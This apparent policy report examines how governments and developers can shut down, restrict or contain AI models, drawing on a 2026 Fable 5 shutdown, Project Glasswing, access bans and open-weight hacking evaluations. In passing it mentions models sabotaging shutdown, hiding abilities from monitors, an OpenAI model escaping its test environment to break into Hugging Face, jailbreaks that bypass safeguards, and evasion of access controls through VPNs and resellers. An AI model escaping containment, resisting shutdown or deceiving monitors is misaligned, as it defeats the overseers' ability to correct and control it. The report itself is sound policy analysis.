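The force of that threat depends on whether Lutnick's order was lawful. Export law mainly covers things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical documents. It also covers a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

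If model weights are a controlled technology, giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco probably counts as a deemed export. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies more clearly to weights than to anything else. Customers of Fable 5 receive the model's answers but not its weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's employees and almost none of its users.

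BIS had long said that this kind of remote use was outside its rules. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that letting someone abroad use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked this power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

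Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that access might slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which a foreign developer puts a huge number of questions to Fable 5 and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak. The rules explicitly exclude from deemed exports the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to a foreign national in the United States, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If the chance of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

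Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Under the rules, technology includes information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. That would justify controls on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named two whole models. Commerce would therefore also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

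The provisions that Lutnick cited also did not fit the case well. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing that risk, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

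On June 23 Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, ending most of what the company wanted the court to stop.

The power to order a shutdown is therefore less dependable than its first use suggests. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated afterwards. It had strong reasons to, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with those plans. Another developer might sue immediately and ask a judge to suspend the order. If the judge agreed, the model would keep running for as long as the case lasted, and the government would lose the speed that makes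 a shutdown useful.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

Switching a model off is the bluntest of many measures its host can take. The idea of a graded set of responses comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which borrowed from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins and sorted the options into five groups. Most of these were used in the Fable 5 episode or could have been.

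| Correction | Examples | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or keep access only for approved ones | Mythos 5 reopened for approved US institutions on June 26 |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests each user can make in an hour, or the total number of users | Could have slowed a mass search for flaws, but would hardly have hindered someone who needed a single exploit |
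| Limits on features | Filter the model's outputs, or let it take in less text at once | Anthropic's new classifier |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using other software | Anthropic could have stopped Fable 5 from working on code |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it | Both models went offline on June 12 |

A developer that hosts its own model can limit how much customers use it and exempt those who need it most. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that raises its limit on requests per hour, then finds that political operatives are using its model in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and similar customers, and most customers notice only that the service is slower. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying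 the culprits.

The paper advises developers to decide beforehand what will trigger each correction and who has the authority to order it, and to write the possibility of a correction into customers' contracts. Customers in sensitive fields also need a fallback. Anthropic had an older model ready to replace Fable 5, but the company had no way to separate its users by nationality, so the order left it with only one practical option.

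A smaller fix might well have been enough in June. Anthropic could have sent every request involving computer code to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, and people could have kept using Fable 5 for everything else. But coding was probably one of the main reasons to want the model. Export law was also a poor tool for getting such a compromise, because a licence requirement controls who may receive something. The government needed a better filter, and it got one through two weeks of private bargaining.

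Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone had built anything on either. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days. If it had been running for a year inside hospitals and power companies, the same order could have endangered lives. A developer that expects such harm will hesitate to pull its model, especially if its customers would then move to a less cautious competitor.

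O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to hosted models, but they show how an open-weight model could weaken the controls on a hosted one. In another of their scenarios, the weights of a strong model leak, and people use it to invent attacks on the filters of a more capable hosted model faster than its developer can block them. The developer considers keeping the service open for its most trusted customers, but the attackers could hack into those accounts, so the developer shuts the hosted model down for everyone.

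### Powers to order a correction

The European Union has the clearest power to order a model off the market. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what deployers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by changing its own servers.

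These powers began to apply on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The law uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, could exceed €9 billion.

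The process can be slow. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to address the risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. In the summer, the Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that less formal talks would be its first choice even after August 2. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected formal action only where such talks failed to settle the AI Office's concerns. Christoph adds that the unit in charge of the riskiest models is small. This process suits careless paperwork better than an urgent problem such as a newly discovered jailbreak. However, a European order would depend mainly on where the provider offers its service, and a provider can check a customer's country more easily than a customer's citizenship.

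The United States has no equivalent law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, would create one. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. The bill would also direct the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that echoes the 2023 paper. The framework could include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential services to an earlier version.

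After certain incidents, the department could order any of these steps. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. That is roughly 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the bill's $500 million threshold, though the largest developers might be able to afford it for a while. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights so that investigators could examine them.

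The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 affair. It says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" and that the bill deals with models whose guardrails are insufficient. The bill's text is narrower, since the department could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended conduct by a model also counts if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

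A jailbreak alone would probably not qualify. When a person tricks a model into helping with a hack, the model is serving that person's goal. Nothing in the Amazon report involved deaths or large losses. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which fairly describes what Amazon's researchers were doing. The Commerce Department also could not act on a fear that foreign spies might use a model later. So if the bill had been law in June, Commerce might still have used export controls.

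The bill better fits the other event that prompted it, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July and broke into the systems of the download site Hugging Face. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether an attack that began inside a test took place "outside" testing.

Some critics of the Fable 5 order would accept a shutdown power if it came with more procedure. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government publish its criteria in advance and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. The finding would go to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Lieu bill provides for a report to Congress and an appeal but sets no expiry date, so an order could remain in force after the emergency ends.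 However, requiring a finding of ongoing harm would stop the government from acting on a dangerous flaw before anyone had exploited it. Only days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

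In late November Lieu, newly chosen as chair of the House Democratic caucus, was pressing Congress to pass the bill before its session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The session ends on January 3, 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

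## Does limiting who may use a model work?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users in June 2026 because it could not tell which of them were foreign. A developer that can tell its users apart can keep a hosted model running for some and refuse others. It might release the model first to a small group of vetted organisations, check the identity of everyone who opens an account, or refuse customers in certain countries or with certain owners. All of these measures require it to find out something about users that they may prefer to hide.

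| Restriction | What the developer must verify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release to vetted users | That each organisation will use the model as agreed and keep its accounts secure | An employee misuses the model, or a thief steals a login |
| Identity checks | That the person opening the account is who they claim to be | People forge or borrow documents, or sell access after passing the check |
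| Bans by country | Where the user is | The user connects through another country |
| Bans by ownership | Who ultimately controls the customer | A subsidiary or a middleman opens the account |

Location is the easiest of these facts to check and to fake. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that early users of ChatGPT needed an IP address (which roughly shows where a computer is) and a phone number from a permitted country. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round the IP check by passing the user's traffic through a computer in a permitted country. Ownership is harder to check, because a company can pay somebody else to open an account. A passport would give much better evidence, but only about the person who opened the account, and that person may have since sold the login.

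### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security firms early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it hoped to give defenders a "head start" by letting them find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The programme began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised free use worth up to $100 million.

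Vetting a group like this is fairly easy because the identity of a company like Microsoft is not in doubt. It is harder to tell whether attackers lacked an equally capable model and whether defenders used the time well.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He has a point, since much weaker models found the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5. But turning a flaw into a working attack is a different skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test of this skill by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. With their safeguards off, the leading US models managed to run code of their own choosing in 20 cases. Kimi K3, an open-weight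 model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July, never did. So three months after Glasswing began, attackers still could not download a model that matched the leading US models at this kind of work.

It is harder to tell how well defenders used those months. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the November 2 version, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had turned up, and says this looks like "a staggering failure".

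That comparison is too harsh. Anthropic had left about 33,000 of the 37,966 unreported, so the maintainers had no chance to fix them. The figure of 217 is also probably much too low. VulnCheck's figure includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed", as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explained. Anthropic (2026) counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, and put the total at 629. VulnCheck emphasized that its count had risen by only 15 since early September, but Anthropic's rose by 208 over about the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) gave for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity, who does VulnCheck's counting, considered the mismatch a sign that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. He may be right, but the mismatch is also a reason to distrust the 217.

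Even 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to Openwall's (2026) copy of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic had probably sent more than half of the reports since late August, so many maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond.

The models find flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to check the findings. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those confirmed had reached a maintainer. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to projects without this check, some because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

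Skipping the check leaves more work for the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six others as low-severity and had yet to assess the remaining nine. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high-severity, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own reasons to be critical, but Anthropic agrees that human review determines how fast the work goes.

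These numbers leave out what the partners fixed in their own products, where the programme may have done the most good. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. No public total exists for the partners' fixes. The numbers also don't show how many users have installed the patches, and an unpatched computer is easier to attack once the fix has revealed where the flaw was.

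VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The low number may mean that the flaws were not very dangerous, as VulnCheck argues, or that defenders fixed the important ones in time. Nobody can observe what attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The limited release did give defenders a head start, which probably helped most at large companies with the staff to check and repair their own code, while volunteer projects mainly got a long list of flaws to fix.

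### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Governments can restrict access too. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block about four weeks later. ChatGPT was far weaker then than today's chatbots, but the episode is still useful evidence because economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT using the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared changes in Italy after the ban with changes in the other two countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all three. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% released a new version of some software on an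 ordinary day. The ban roughly halved that share in Italy for two business days, after which it recovered. The paper's summary overstates this as a 50% fall in output, since broader measures of activity did not clearly change.

Italians also looked for ways to get round the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale where the busiest day scores 100, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. The use of bridges, unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9%. The authors suggest that programmers lost two days finding a way to regain access.

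A larger version of the study, which replaced the first, did not find that output halved. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked more than 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after, and found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. As in the first version, circumvention of the ban jumped.

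Four days is a short time over which to measure software work, though. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole of Italy's ban, and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%. They also checked whether VPNs or rival chatbots had distorted the result and concluded that this was unlikely.

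The ban could hardly have had that effect if every Italian had found a way around it, so it probably kept some people off ChatGPT, particularly at work, where employers often forbid VPNs. A safety measure has the least reason to stop these people. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime won't be deterred by an employer's VPN policy.

### Bans on users in China

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China has restrictions of its own. Bao and colleagues measured whether scientists in these countries used it anyway. They asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of old abstracts, then trained a classifier to recognise the resulting style, such as frequent use of the word "delve". From running the classifier on new scientific papers, they estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT on about 12.6% of them by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher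 in countries without legal access. Most papers from those countries came from China, and the gap appeared before the public there could use a major Chinese chatbot.

One possible explanation is that scientists who don't write English every day need more help with it, so Chinese use would have been even higher without the ban. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in those under restrictions. The ban may still have had some effect, but a great deal of use clearly continued. Scientists are better than most people at finding workarounds, so the result may not hold for the general public.

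Many of them probably used resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that sell unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 187 academic papers that had relied on them. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17. The team tested three services closely and found that buyers often didn't get the model they paid for. Of 24 connections tested, 11 failed a check of whether the advertised model was answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of a set of medical exam questions right through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. A ban can therefore make access worse without ending it. Unreliable access is a nuisance for a scientist and could be a real obstacle for a criminal who needs a model's best work, but a buyer can test several resellers and keep one that provides the advertised model.

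Bans may also help competitors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an argument about countries that cannot train leading models themselves, predicts that severe restrictions will push demand towards informal channels and providers outside Western regulation. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), doubts about access to foreign models may have made open ones more attractive in China. If so, a ban on using one hosted model encourages people to build substitutes that no foreign government can switch off.

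### Distillation through disguised accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of evading this restriction to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

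| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

The traffic averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer might easily send. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers that spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and mixed it with other customers' requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups were the most common way to gain access, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on them.

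Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. Hundreds of accounts would send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, sometimes with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its announcement includes no reply from the three companies and none of the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic competes with all three and lobbies for tighter export controls on chips, but its account is detailed, and it says other companies saw the same activity.

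People disagree much more about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic argues that the three developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. If that is right, their success is weak evidence that China can keep up despite the chip controls. After Kimi K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Fable 5.

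According to The Decoder, the hacking tests offer some support for this. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits, and Anthropic's classifiers block requests for exploits. Claude's public answers would include plenty of ordinary code but very few attacks, so a model trained on them might well show the same pattern.

There are other explanations for the same pattern. In CAISI's records, Chinese models have trailed American ones at hacking since early 2025, long before Fable 5 existed, and Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill. Moonshot would also have had weeks at most to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, since Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and then from July 1, and Kimi K3 came out in July. This is not impossible, as Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's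 release. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips despite export controls, which would help explain its progress without distillation.

Claude is unlikely to be the main cause of DeepSeek's progress, because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's own figures. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more, and those millions of worked examples very likely improved their models' coding. But nobody outside those companies can say by how much. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results.

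### When selective access works

Limited access works best when few people have a legitimate need for the model, the developer can verify who they are, and nobody can get an equally capable model elsewhere. For Mythos Preview, the first two conditions held from the start, and the third seems to have held for several months, at least for writing exploits. Italy's ban on ChatGPT met none of these conditions. Millions of people had good reasons to use a chatbot, the block relied on users' location, which anyone could fake, and rivals such as Claude and Google's Bard stayed available.

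A developer can supervise its users more closely, as well as vet them, when there are few of them. With 50 customers, it can ask one about an odd request, enforce its contract with that customer, and notice when an account's activity changes. A developer with millions of customers has to rely on automated checks, which work better against people who need many answers from the model. Distilling a model takes thousands or millions of answers, which eventually form a visible pattern, whereas a hacker might need only one good session. A ban on Chinese users is therefore more likely to slow down Moonshot than to stop a lone criminal in Shanghai with a borrowed login.

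Restricting a dangerous skill to a few users also makes it harder to copy, because a rival can't train on answers it never receives. This may be why Kimi K3 lagged at exploits, if the theory about distillation is correct. But withholding answers does not stop a rival from developing the skill on its own. Substitutes already exist for ordinary work. Open-weight models match closed ones on several commercially valuable tasks at much lower prices, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Some American firms have moved work to Chinese models.

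The British institute has estimated that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by four to seven months. On that estimate, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. At the start of November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no fix. To make better use of the next head start, a developer could pay more people to check and repair flaws before it gives more people a model that helps find them.

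## What can still be controlled once a model's weights are public?

A developer's head start ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Nobody can then switch that model off, close its users' accounts or put a better filter on every copy. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, wrote that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Some controls remain, mostly over the companies that host models and over the decision to publish weights.

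### Why nobody can undo a release

After its first LLaMA model leaked in early 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, but people were sharing the files through BitTorrent, which moves data directly between users' computers and so has no central server to shut down. By mid-March, hobbyists had a version running on laptops. In July, Meta itself published the weights of the next model, Llama 2.

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in October 2022. In late August 2024 it deleted the model's official page on Hugging Face. Runway gave no public reason, though researchers at Stanford had reported eight months earlier that the collection of web images used to train the model included child sexual abuse material. Some software that fetched the model from that page stopped working. Users then uploaded copies elsewhere, including to other Hugging Face pages, and anyone who already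 had the file could keep using it.

Some of a hosted model's safeguards, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans, work because every request passes through the host's servers, so they have no effect on a copy running on someone else's machine. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A downloaded copy keeps this training, but whoever holds the weights can usually remove it cheaply with more training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards anyway. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified its next model, GLM-5.3, once the weights were public.

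*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that hosted models share this weakness when the developer lets customers retrain them. But a host can inspect a customer's training examples and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

This permanence also benefits honest users. Fable 5's customers lost their model in one evening, but a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it as long as it likes and never has to send patients' data to the developer.

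### How far open-weight models trail

Release is permanent, so its timing matters a lot. Capability lag is the time between when an ability first appears in a leading hosted model and when it appears in an open-weight one. AISI estimated the lag for hacking by testing GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, then looking for older hosted models with similar results.

One test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were within reach of someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suited people with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 suited those with three to ten years, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments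 of text) per attempt.

The institute also tested the models on simulated networks. The main test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker has got inside. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
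| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

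The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the true costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and the extra attempts can make up for some lack of skill.

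AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It puts less trust in the network results, which come from only a few networks. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack hacking skill, or it may have trouble with long plans in general. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company could be harder to break into. The study covers only hacking, and the lag could be quite different in other fields, such as biology. AISI also declined to predict whether open-weight models would soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

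### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The first evidence suggested that they would not. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released in late July. As the last section described, it never managed to run its own code in the Chrome tests. The benchmark, ExploitBench, also counts earlier stages of an attack, such as crashing the program. With those stages included, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, against an average of 76% for the US models, according to The Decoder.

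*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest hosted models completed it six and seven times. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The results are preliminary, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

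Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In the Anthropic team's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. That difference matters when people use GLM-5.3 through a hosting service, but much less when an attacker has the weights and can remove the safeguards.

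Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level hosted models reached 6 to 7 months earlier. His figure comes from an index by the research group Epoch AI, so it may not exactly match AISI's.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as June's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The institute judged that the lag had "broadly held". Open-weight models therefore reproduced the jump of April 2026 in roughly the time the July estimate implied.

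Hosted models kept improving in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag between hosted and downloadable models holds, a downloadable model will be able to do the same around the middle of 2027.

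### What a lag of a few months means

A lag in months does not say how much weaker the open-weight model is. That depends on how fast the leading models are improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The ratio between a hosted model and an open-weight one would then be:

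Ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

If an open-weight model lags the best hosted model by 4 months, the hosted model can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long. With a lag of 7 months, the ratio is about 3.9. If the best hosted model could handle tasks that take a person 27 hours, roughly the top of METR's current range for public models, the open-weight model could handle tasks that take between 7 and 12.5 hours.

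This is only an illustration, because METR's tasks are largely software engineering and AISI's are hacking, and an open-weight model might trail by different amounts in the two. But the formula shows why open-weight models may not be catching up in ability even if their lag is shrinking. If task lengths doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leading model could. At today's faster pace, it could handle tasks about a quarter as long.

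### The lag as time to prepare

In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the lag an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argued against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

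Toner accepts that AI could make terrible attacks easier, but she objects that reproducing any given ability gets much cheaper once somebody has achieved it. A government can monitor the largest training runs because few organisations can afford them. Containing a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, is much harder because every year more people can afford a model that has it. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

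She proposes using the buffer to prepare instead. Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, pay for defensive tools that use the best models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this involves no AI, and these measures help no matter which model an attacker uses.

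Better tests of what models will soon be able to do would lengthen the buffer by letting people start preparing sooner, and a delay in publishing weights would give them more time to finish. Toner therefore supports limited delays, but she rejects trying to permanently stop an ability from spreading. She warns that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already released more dangerous. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

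The idea's weak point is the time available. Four to seven months is long enough to repair a browser but not to rebuild the computer systems of a national health service. Even repairs can be slow, as Project Glasswing showed.

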